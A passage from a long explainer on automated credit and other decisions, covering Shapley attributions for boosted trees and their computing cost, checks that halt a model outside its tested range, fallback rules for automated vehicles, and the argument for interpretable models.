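Many credit and fraud models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Their output changes in jumps, so integrated gradients does not suit them. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for such models, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes it in detail. Because a tree checks only a few features on the way to each leaf (end point), the algorithm can work out in one pass how all possible sets of features would be distributed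 among the leaves, without trying each set separately. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to a default choice for fraud models built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. The refused applicant would have got the loan with low utilisation or without the late payment, but not with a longer file alone. The attributions would not have shown this, because they give the short file five points, which might suggest that a longer history would help. They also rank utilisation above the late payment, although fixing either would be enough. If the late payment belongs to a stranger, getting the bureau to correct the file may be much easier than paying down the cards.

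Nair and colleagues suggest that a lender could combine attributions and counterfactuals by using the nearest acceptable applicant as the baseline. If the lender compared the refused applicant with someone identical except for the late payment, it would attribute all 15 points of the difference to the late payment. They see two difficulties. The line between acceptance and refusal comes from data and is uncertain, and the lender would have to explain to different customers why it had compared them with different people. Some features are also easier to change than others, so the acceptable applicant with the closest numbers may not be the easiest one to match.

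### Grouping features in boosted credit models

Many features in real credit files depend on one another. Utilisation, for example, is the card balance divided by the limit. An attribution method that replaces one of these three values and leaves the others alone gives the model a record that no applicant could have.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid this by sorting the features into six groups and always replacing a whole group at a time. Their method extends the Wells Fargo method, which Sudjianto also worked on. For each refused applicant, the software picks 50 people who only just passed. It compares the applicant with each of them by running the model on every mixture of their two files, taking each group whole from one file or the other. With six groups there are 2⁶ = 64 mixtures per comparison, or 3,200 for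 the applicant. The software then computes each group's Shapley value and averages it over the 50 comparisons. The group with the largest average is the leading candidate to be named in the letter.

They tested the method on simulated credit files, for which they knew the true formula for default risk. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of refused applicants, and revolving credit, the group of inputs that includes utilisation, was the leading reason for 26%. When they replaced the trained model with the true formula but compared applicants with the same people who had narrowly passed, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants, so errors in the model seldom changed it. It changed more often when they chose different people for the comparison.

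In 9,443 real files from a FICO dataset on home-equity credit lines, late payments were the main reason for 39% of refusals and revolving credit for 32%. The refusals were hypothetical because Sudjianto and Burakov set the cutoff themselves, and they had no actual refusal letters to compare with their results.

A drawback of grouping is that the lender still has to work out which specific reason to write. If the leading group is revolving credit, the reason could be "high utilisation", "high balance" or "low limit". The lender also can't save time by running TreeSHAP on the single features and adding up the results, because the sum can differ from the value the group would get as a single player. Suppose a model adds 12 points only if three features are all present. Each feature gets 4 points, so any two of them get 8 between them. If those two form a group, the group and the third feature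 split the 12 points equally, and the group gets 6.

Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against reading an attribution as evidence about the applicant's actual risk. In the simulation, revolving credit accounted for an average of 0.42 log odds of the refused applicants' score gap. But once the rest of the file was known, the information about revolving credit raised the log odds of default by only 0.19 on average, partly because late payments and credit inquiries reveal the same financial stress. A lender that wants to know how much a characteristic adds to what it already knows about an applicant needs the second figure, because the attribution only describes how the model reached its score.

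### What attributions cost to compute

Computing exact Shapley values for a model with n features takes 2ⁿ evaluations per baseline, one for each possible set of features. That is 8 for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Nair and colleagues consider 20 features manageable and recommend grouping features when there are more.

The usual alternative is to sample some of the orderings at random, which introduces error. In the loan example, utilisation gets 20 points in half of the orderings and 30 in the other half. An average over 100 random orderings would typically miss the true value of 25 by about half a point, and the lender would need four times as many orderings to halve that error. Two runs on the same applicant could also give slightly different numbers, so the log must include the random seed to make them reproducible. Sampling takes a lot of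 computation for whole datasets. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reasonably precise values for about 10,700 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features, would take almost two days of processor time.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind. Its running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 16 leaves each needs on the order of 1,000 × 16 × 16 = 256,000 steps, however many features it has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), a model with 500 trees took about 48 times as long to explain as one with 10, close to the 50-fold increase in the number of trees.

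How long this takes for a single decision depends mostly on the size of the trees, as tests in *QuadraSHAP* (2026) and *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) show:

| Source | Method and data | Milliseconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| *QuadraSHAP* | TreeSHAP, artificial data with 10 features, smallest to largest trees | 0.009 to 169 |
| *QuadraSHAP* | TreeSHAP, five text datasets | 27 to 1,707 |
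| *QuadraSHAP* | Linear TreeSHAP, the same text datasets | 7 to 87 |
| *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* | SHAP, alerts about attacks on mobile networks | 30 to 34 |

Papers sometimes report explanation time as a multiple of prediction time, which can mislead. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a prediction takes only tens of microseconds, even a moderate explanation time gives a large multiple. An explanation that takes 10 milliseconds may be 500 times slower than the prediction, but a loan applicant would not notice the delay.

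Computing time rises steeply if the lender compares each applicant with a large reference population, because the standard software repeats the work for every reference case. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), explaining a fraud dataset against 100 reference cases took 177 seconds on an ordinary processor and 11 on a graphics processor, and the time grew in proportion to the number of reference cases. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that using a full-sized reference population would take several days. Both papers present faster algorithms. Using a small sample of reference cases saves time but brings back sampling error, whose variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023).

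An organisation can leave some explanations until after the decision. For card fraud, where the check must finish within a fraction of a second, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends running TreeSHAP on every transaction, with a limit of 50 milliseconds. It reserves counterfactuals, which take about 100 milliseconds each, for the estimated 2 to 5% of blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews.

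A lender has more time. It could compute attributions immediately for refusals, which need a letter, and compute those for approvals overnight or on request. Computing them later works only if the lender's decision record includes the inputs, the model version and the baseline.

### Finding faults and drift

Supporters also expect attributions to reveal faults that the usual statistics miss. Lundberg and colleagues tested this with hospital data on 147,000 procedures, using a model that predicted how long each procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of data and then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical data-processing mistake. The problem was not apparent in the model's overall error, but when they used Shapley values to divide the error among the features,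 the chart for room 6 clearly showed when the swap had happened.

The same charts revealed two problems that nobody had planted. A temporary configuration fault in the hospital's record system affected some procedures under general anaesthetic. New technology and staffing also gradually changed how long a certain heart procedure took, so a feature that had originally improved the predictions began to make them worse.

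A lender could not do the same with the log entry shown above, because Lundberg and colleagues divided the model's error, not its output, among the inputs. Calculating the error requires knowing the true outcome. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. Nair and colleagues count defaults over 18 months, and the Equifax models use two years.

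In the meantime, the lender can monitor the attributions of the scores. If the bureau changed its data format and every file appeared empty, the average contribution of utilisation would fall to zero overnight. A simple chart of how many applicants have high utilisation would show the same fall without attributions. Attributions are more likely to be worth logging in a model with hundreds of features, where small changes in the data are common and staff need to know which changes are affecting the scores.

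## The case for halting outside the limits a system was tested for

Decision records and attribution logs describe a decision after the system has made it, so neither would have stopped the loan to the newcomer with an empty credit file. Supporters of automatic halts think preventing such an error matters more than explaining it.

They also argue that test results apply only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the lender tries its model on 10,000 past borrowers, all with some borrowing history, and finds that it predicted correctly for 95% of them. That result doesn't show how well the model predicts for people with no borrowing history, and the lender won't find out until their loans fall due. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a model should have accurate predictions, reliable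 estimates of its uncertainty, and a way to tell whether a new case falls inside the range where people can trust the model.

Official guidance in chemistry has included this idea since 2004. That year, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, agreed on five principles for judging the models regulators use to predict from a molecule's structure whether a chemical is toxic. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of how well it fits and predicts, and "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". Only the last principle is qualified, so a model that nobody can explain can satisfy the principles as long as it has stated limits and meets the other requirements.

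The principles do not specify how to draw the limits, and there is still no standard method. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) tested eight techniques and noted that the applicability domain has no clear and universal definition.

### Comparing a new case with the training data

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and halts if a new case falls outside any of these ranges. This check is easy to explain to an applicant, but a single extreme case in the training data can stretch a range so far that the check rarely triggers a halt.

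Leverage is less sensitive to one extreme case. It measures how far a new case lies from the average of the training data, relative to how spread out those data are. For a single feature x and n training cases with mean x̄, the formula is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Suppose a lender built a model on 50 borrowers, using only their incomes in thousands of dollars. The mean income was 40, and the squared deviations from it add up to 5,000. For new applicants with incomes of 55 and 75, the leverage is

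- income 55: 1/50 + 15²/5,000 = 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065
- income 75: 1/50 + 35²/5,000 = 0.02 + 0.245 = 0.265

The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training cases. That average is the number of coefficients in the model divided by n. A straight line has two coefficients, so the cut-off is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12. The system decides the first case and halts on the second. It would accept any income between about 17.6 and 62.4.

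The factor of three is a convention, but leverage has a statistical meaning. In a linear regression, the variance of the fitted line at any point is proportional to the leverage there. The estimate for an income of 75 therefore has about four times the variance of the estimate for 55. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the relationship stays linear up to 75, where the lender has little or no data to confirm it.

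With several features, leverage also takes account of how they vary together, which range checks ignore. Suppose the lender adds annual rent, with a mean of 8 and squared deviations adding up to 200. In the training data, people with higher incomes paid higher rents, and the correlation r was 0.9. The formula for two features is

h = 1/n + (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here, a is the applicant's deviation from the mean income divided by √5,000, and b is the deviation from the mean rent divided by √200. With three coefficients, the cut-off rises to 3 × 3/50 = 0.18. If the training data contained incomes from 20 to 62 and rents from 4 to 12, two applicants with the same income could get these results:

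| Income | Rent | Range check | Leverage | Leverage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 11 | pass | 0.067 | pass |
| 55 | 5 | pass | 0.92 | halt |

Many borrowers paid rent of about 5, and many earned about 55, but hardly anyone did both. The second applicant may share a house or have mistyped the rent. The check cannot distinguish between the two, so a loan officer would have to ask.

*Assessing Model Applicability*, a tutorial on laboratory medicine, applies the same idea to blood tests. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks cases in the same order as leverage. The cut-off is the 99.9th percentile of the distances in the training data, so one training case in a thousand would fail. The most distant sample in the validation data had a sodium level of 83 (a healthy level is about 140) and a glucose level of 1,500 (many times the normal value). Nearly all the other values were far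 too low, which suggests that sugar solution from a drip had diluted the blood. Well-chosen ranges for each value would have stopped this sample too. The distance check is more useful for samples in which each value looks normal on its own but the combination is unusual.

The tutorial uses *applicable*, a free package by Gotti and Kuhn (2026) that collects several methods for such checks. One of them, which the tutorial recommends when there are many features, first condenses correlated features into a smaller set.

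Leverage can fail badly when the training data form separate groups. The mean of 40 and the sum of 5,000 in the income example could come from 25 people who earned 30 and 25 who earned 50. An applicant with an income of 40 would then have the lowest possible leverage, 0.02, although nobody in the training data earned close to that. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the training cases, has a similar weakness. Schultz and colleagues give the example of cases arranged in a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle.

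A nearest-neighbour check would detect the gap. It measures the average distance from the new case to, say, the five closest training cases and halts if that average is too large. The average is 10 for an income of 40 and 1 for an income of 31. The lender first has to put the features on a common scale, because otherwise a difference of a few hundred dollars in income would outweigh whether an applicant had a late payment. It also has to choose a distance formula and the number of neighbours, and Schultz and colleagues complain that so many possible choices make it hard to find a robust version. If the lender looks only at the closest case, an applicant who resembles one very unusual borrower passes as easily as an applicant who resembles hundreds.

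Density estimates take account of how many training cases are nearby. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small hump over each training case and adds up the humps:

density(x) = (1/nw) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/w)

K is the shape of the hump and w is its width. Schultz and colleagues use a hump that falls to zero at distance w. With w = 5, the density at an income of 40 is zero because all the training cases are 10 away. If the lender had also trained on one person who earned 90, the density there would be one twenty-fifth of the density at 30, which 25 people earned. The lender could set its cut-off between those two densities.

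Schultz and colleagues base this cut-off on the model's errors. They test the model on cases left out of its training, label each case or group of cases as inside or outside the domain by the size of the error, and look for the density that best separates the two. They also try labels based on chemical similarity and on whether the model's uncertainty estimates were right. In their tests on materials data, cases with low density generally had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. The 99.9th percentile in the blood-test example, by contrast, only identifies rare cases. But the error-based method requires known outcomes for some unfamiliar cases, which a lender that has never lent to newcomers does not have.

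None of these checks would stop the newcomer's loan if the lender applied them only to the model's three features. The newcomer has low utilisation, no late payments and a short file. So does someone who opened a card a year ago and always paid it off, and the training data may contain hundreds of such people. The software removed the difference between a short file and an empty one when it reduced the bureau report to three yes/no answers, so the lender has to run the check on the report itself.

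### Using the model's confidence

None of the checks above use the model's output. A lender could instead halt when the model's confidence is low. If the model gives a probability for each outcome, its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If it gives a single number, the lender can train many versions of the model on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. Schultz and colleagues estimate uncertainty this way, then adjust the estimates to match the errors they observe.

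Low confidence usually indicates an ambiguous case, such as an applicant whose file resembles those of roughly equal numbers of people who repaid and people who defaulted. But a model may be very confident about an unfamiliar case. Suppose the log odds of repayment in a lender's model are (income − 30)/10. The model gives an applicant who earns 55 a 92% chance of repaying and an applicant who earns 75 a 99% chance. The leverage check halted on the second applicant, but a confidence check would let that applicant through more easily than the first. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real systems and how well any of the checks detects unfamiliar cases.

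Conformal prediction uses the model's confidence in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The lender needs some past borrowers who played no part in training and whose outcomes it knows, say 99 of them. It also chooses an error rate, say 10%, and then takes these steps:

1. For each of the 99 borrowers, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high number means that the model did badly.
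2. Sort the numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6.
3. For a new applicant, list every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

For an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying, the list contains only "repay", so the system decides. For an applicant with a 55% chance, the list contains both "repay" and "default", so the system halts.

The list is guaranteed to include the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers. The applicant's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with theirs, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce many lists that contain both outcomes.

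The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if the new applicants differ from the old ones, so the guarantee lapses in the situation that most worries supporters of halts. The guarantee is also an average over all applicants. The lists could be right for 95% of people with long files and for only half of those with short files. The guarantee also doesn't limit errors to 10% of the decisions that the system makes itself. If 20% of applicants get lists containing both outcomes, those lists cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other 80%, where the error rate could reach 10/80 = 12.5%.

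A lender can use the same ranking to set the cut-off for a distance check. If the system halts only when a new applicant is farther from the training data than all 99 held-out borrowers, it will halt for no more than 1% of applicants from the original population. This limits false alarms but gives no assurance that the check will stop the cases it should.

### When it pays to abstain

Every halt takes up at least an officer's time. In 1970, C. K. Chow, a researcher on machine recognition of printed characters, derived a rule for when a system should halt rather than decide. Suppose that an error carries a loss of 1, a correct decision a loss of 0 and a halt a loss of c. If the most probable outcome has probability p, deciding has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore decide only if 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently, if p is at least 1 − c.

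If an error costs the lender $1,000 and a review costs $100, then c is 0.1 and the system should decide only when the model assigns one outcome a probability of at least 90%. If a review costs more than $500, the system should never abstain when there are only two possible outcomes, since one of them always has a probability of at least 50%.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage but should also lower the error rate among the cases that the system still decides. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications. The model is 98% sure about 600 of them, 92% sure about 250, 80% sure about 100 and 60% sure about 50. If these probabilities are accurate, the trade-off looks like this:

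| Decide only if the model is at least | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among decided cases | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 100% | 72 | 7.2% | $72,000 |
| 70% sure | 95% | 52 | 5.5% | $57,000 |
| 90% sure | 85% | 32 | 3.8% | $47,000 |
| 95% sure | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | $52,000 |

Chow's threshold of 90% has the lowest total cost. Raising it to 95% would prevent another 20 errors, saving $20,000, but would require 250 more reviews, costing $25,000. A vendor who advertises a 2% error rate without giving the coverage is therefore leaving out half of the result.

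The calculation treats all errors alike, but a default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer, so the two outcomes would need different thresholds. The cost of a review should also include the mistakes that loan officers make. Most importantly, the rule relies on the model's probabilities. It works for ambiguous cases if those probabilities are accurate, but in the income example it would skip the review and approve the applicant who earns 75. A lender that wants protection against unfamiliar cases also needs a distance or density check.

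### From one case to a whole system

Abstaining on one case is the mildest kind of halt. The newcomer's application waits for a loan officer while the system keeps processing the others. The delay may be annoying, but delaying a loan application is not dangerous.

A lender can leave a case in a queue, but a moving car can't wait. When its software reaches its limits, someone or something has to keep steering, so the halt takes the form of a handover to the driver. This works only if the driver is awake and in the driver's seat, with enough time to understand the traffic, so the car needs a second fallback in case the handover fails.

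Suspending a whole model is appropriate when the inputs drift, meaning that the cases as a group no longer resemble the training data. Checks on single cases can miss this. If a fault at the bureau empties two-thirds of the files, each affected applicant appears to have low utilisation, which is perfectly ordinary. Only the proportions look wrong. Credit analysts often measure such changes with the population stability index:

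PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If 30% of applicants had high utilisation in the training data, the fault would reduce that share to 10%. The index is then (0.1 − 0.3) × ln(0.1/0.3) + (0.9 − 0.7) × ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The lender would stop automatic decisions and send every application to its staff, including those from people whose files were intact. It would need enough staff to handle them, so a model that normally decides 95% of cases is hard to suspend for long.

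Trading firms need a fast cut-off. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it for inadequate safeguards. A trading cut-off usually monitors what the algorithm does, such as the number and value of its orders or its losses, rather than whether market conditions resemble the training data. This makes it useful against bugs as well as unfamiliar conditions. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling them does not reverse completed trades, so the firm may still own many shares it never meant to buy.

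### Limits and fallbacks for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles describe many of the limits in words, as an operational design domain, instead of computing them from training data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of an online register of vehicle rules, defines the domain as applying to a feature, not the whole vehicle. One car could have a motorway feature for dry weather and a parking feature that works only at walking pace.

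A narrow domain reduces what the manufacturer has to prove. If a feature never drives in snow, nobody needs to show that it is safe in snow. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that this holds only if the vehicle can stay inside its domain throughout the trip. Snow can start while the car is on the motorway, so the manufacturer has to plan how the car will reach a condition of acceptably low risk, usually a safe stop. The paper recommends a hierarchy of such conditions because faults vary. A car that has lost one camera may still be able to reach the next exit, while a car that has lost its steering motor may only be able to brake.

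In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two regulations have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company Autocrypt. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to incorporate into their own laws. UN Regulation No. 185 allows countries to recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

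The draft global regulation requires each manufacturer to describe its operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the description must include roads, speeds, weather, traffic, lighting and geographic limits.

A feature's duties at the edge of its domain depend partly on whether it relies on a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to drive. The rules classify features that do as ADSF-1 and those that don't as ADSF-2. As Autocrypt describes the duties, an ADSF-1 feature asks the fallback user to take over and must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safe and controlled state. An ADSF-2 feature must be able to reach that condition without help. SAE, an association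 of vehicle engineers, has proposed clarifying in the official guidance that either kind of feature must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving its domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how. Under another proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the vehicle would end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Depending on the situation and what the vehicle can still do, it might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking spot. Stopping in a live lane can itself cause a crash.

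In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to close gaps in the handover rules, none of which is part of the adopted text. One would require an ADSF-1 feature to go to a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time for a safe handover. Otherwise, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, an unprepared person could end up in control. Another would require the software to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the car begins to respond unsafely. A third would tighten the definition of a "suitably engaged" user, who would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls.

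China has written its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Level 3 system drives itself but may ask a person, the fallback user, to take control. If that person fails to take over, the standard requires the system to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and to be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules also provide for something close to suspending a whole model. A British paper for the same discussions lists remote termination among the reasons a vehicle might have to reach a mitigated risk condition, along with collisions, faults, failed handovers and leaving the domain. Remote termination disables a driving feature until someone lifts the order. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault could stop the feature in many cars without waiting for each car to detect the problem.

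The manufacturer still sets most of the limits. The rules contain broad requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that they set no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

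This flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it can leave the same gap as a range check. A manufacturer might list rain, darkness and roadworks as acceptable conditions after testing each separately, and the car could then meet all three at once. An authority that reviews the safety case can ask for evidence about such combinations, but without independent review the public has to rely on the manufacturer's own assessment. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised this concern in its comments to the US road safety agency, which mostly lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It asked for independent assessment of safety cases, and for crash reports to state whether the system was outside its domain and whether it had asked a person to intervene or begun to move to a minimal risk condition. If the agency also knew how many miles were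 driven, it could begin to compare how often different manufacturers' vehicles crash outside their limits.

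## The case for simple models, or for tested results, instead of added explanations

A lender adds decision records, attribution logs and halts to a model it has already chosen. Some critics would rather the lender chose a model simple enough for staff and applicants to read its formula. Others would accept a model that nobody can read, provided it has passed demanding tests. Neither group puts much trust in explanations that separate software produces after the decision.

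### A formula that is its own explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand directly. She defines a black box as a model either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret because a company owns it.

If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

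This argument is strongest against a second model that imitates the first, like the simple regression that Equifax tested. Exact Shapley values are computed from the model itself, but they do not show that the short file never changes the outcome. Anyone who can read the loan formula and knows the threshold can work that out.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for three entries. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score omits it. They would see the omission if they could read the model.

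### Scoring systems, short trees and additive models

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few characteristics and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Software can now search for the best one, for example by trying whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizing each characteristic used. One five-item system that Rudin describes estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and the system estimates a 73% risk for a total of two points.

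Decision trees and rule lists use "if" and "then" instead of points. To keep them short, the software minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to prevent at least one error per hundred training cases. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods add one rule at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, an algorithm that can rule out large groups of lists at once, found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. That list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data.

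The loan decision fits into a tree with two questions: whether the applicant has high utilisation, and whether they paid late in the past year. The lender refuses if both answers are yes and lends otherwise. This tree reproduces all eight rows of the table without using the short file, and the applicant can see from it that fixing either problem would be enough. Rudin points out that even a lender with hundreds of refusal rules could give each applicant just one rule that applied to them. However, an applicant who met two of the rules could fix the problem named in the refusal letter and still be refused.

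Additive models are more flexible. Their general form, with pairwise terms, is

score = c + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how the score changes with one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a grid for two features together. The loan formula is a small example, with terms 20u, 15d and 10(u × t). The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves with boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that its explanations of single predictions are exact, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions. The lender could report the ten points for the combination of utilisation and a short file as a separate item, without dividing them between the two features.

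Thirty features form 435 possible pairs, so the lender would have to leave most of them out to keep the model readable. A model of this form also cannot represent an effect that depends on three features at once.

### How accurate readable models are

Rudin argues that when the data are a table with meaningful columns, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Staff gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In 2018, FICO required competition entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and an additive model that Rudin had worked on won a prize.

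Rudin argues that limited data often allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. But two equally accurate models may give different results for the same applicant, so a refusal can depend on which one the lender happened to choose.

More recent comparisons are larger. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 types of model on them. These are some of the results after tuning:

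| Task and measure | Linear model | EBM | Best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, AUC (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Customers leaving a company, AUC (higher is better) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Strength of concrete, typical error (lower is better) | 8.16 | 4.43 | 4.17 |
| Noise from an aerofoil, typical error (lower is better) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the EBM would get 783 right and the best model 788. A lender might accept five more errors per 1,000 pairs to have a readable model. An engineer predicting aerofoil noise probably would not choose the EBM, since its error on that task was 76% larger.

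The best opaque models now outperform simple ones. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for 99 methods on the same 51 datasets. A lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons for every one lost.

| Method | Elo | Average error reduction available from the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the leader | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,389 | 17% |
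| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

By these ratings, the EBM would lose to Kumo-Tabular about 99% of the time and to CatBoost about 72% of the time. Elo counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so the last column is more useful to someone choosing a model. Judging by that column, a lender would usually lose little by replacing boosted trees with an EBM, but considerably more by not using the newest models. Rudin's statement that no algorithm clearly dominates on tabular data was reasonable in 2018 but is now out of date.

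The new leaders are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take a lender's past cases as context and predict new ones without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that they also lead on tables that include free text or images. In the company's own tests, however, conventional neural networks did best on very large tables, on cases later than the training data, and on cases from new groups, such as another hospital. Lenders always predict for later applicants, and TabArena leaves out tasks of that kind. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes them, but Cheng and colleagues' results for it cover 41 methods, none of which is an EBM, so it is unclear how much accuracy a lender would give up by choosing an EBM.

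A lender also has no obvious choice among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 216 datasets. EBMs had a slight advantage on yes/no outcomes, but the results of most other models overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which model would do best, so the lender would have to try several. Models designed to be especially compact also took longer to train.

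Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because regulators would not have to decide what counts as "equally well". It would also let the public judge whether five more correct pairs in a thousand are worth the loss of a readable formula.

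### Images, text and agents

A scoring system needs meaningful inputs, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. They show which parts they matched, but a person still has to guess whether the match was based on colour, shape or background.

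Text poses a similar problem, and agents are harder still, because a language model with billions of parameters may choose a different series of steps for each case. A lender could restrict the language model to extracting facts from documents and let a scoring system make the decision. The last step would then be readable, but the lender still couldn't see how the language model arrived at the facts.

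A readable formula can also leave an ordinary lending decision unexplained. Suppose the formula were 10 + 40v, where v is a fraud flag from an outside vendor. Anyone could read it, but a refused applicant would learn only that the vendor had flagged them. Even a readable formula will also count a stranger's late payment if it is recorded in the applicant's file by mistake.

### Testing instead of explaining

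In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods for explaining medical models can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, and they warn against requiring explainability for systems in clinical use.

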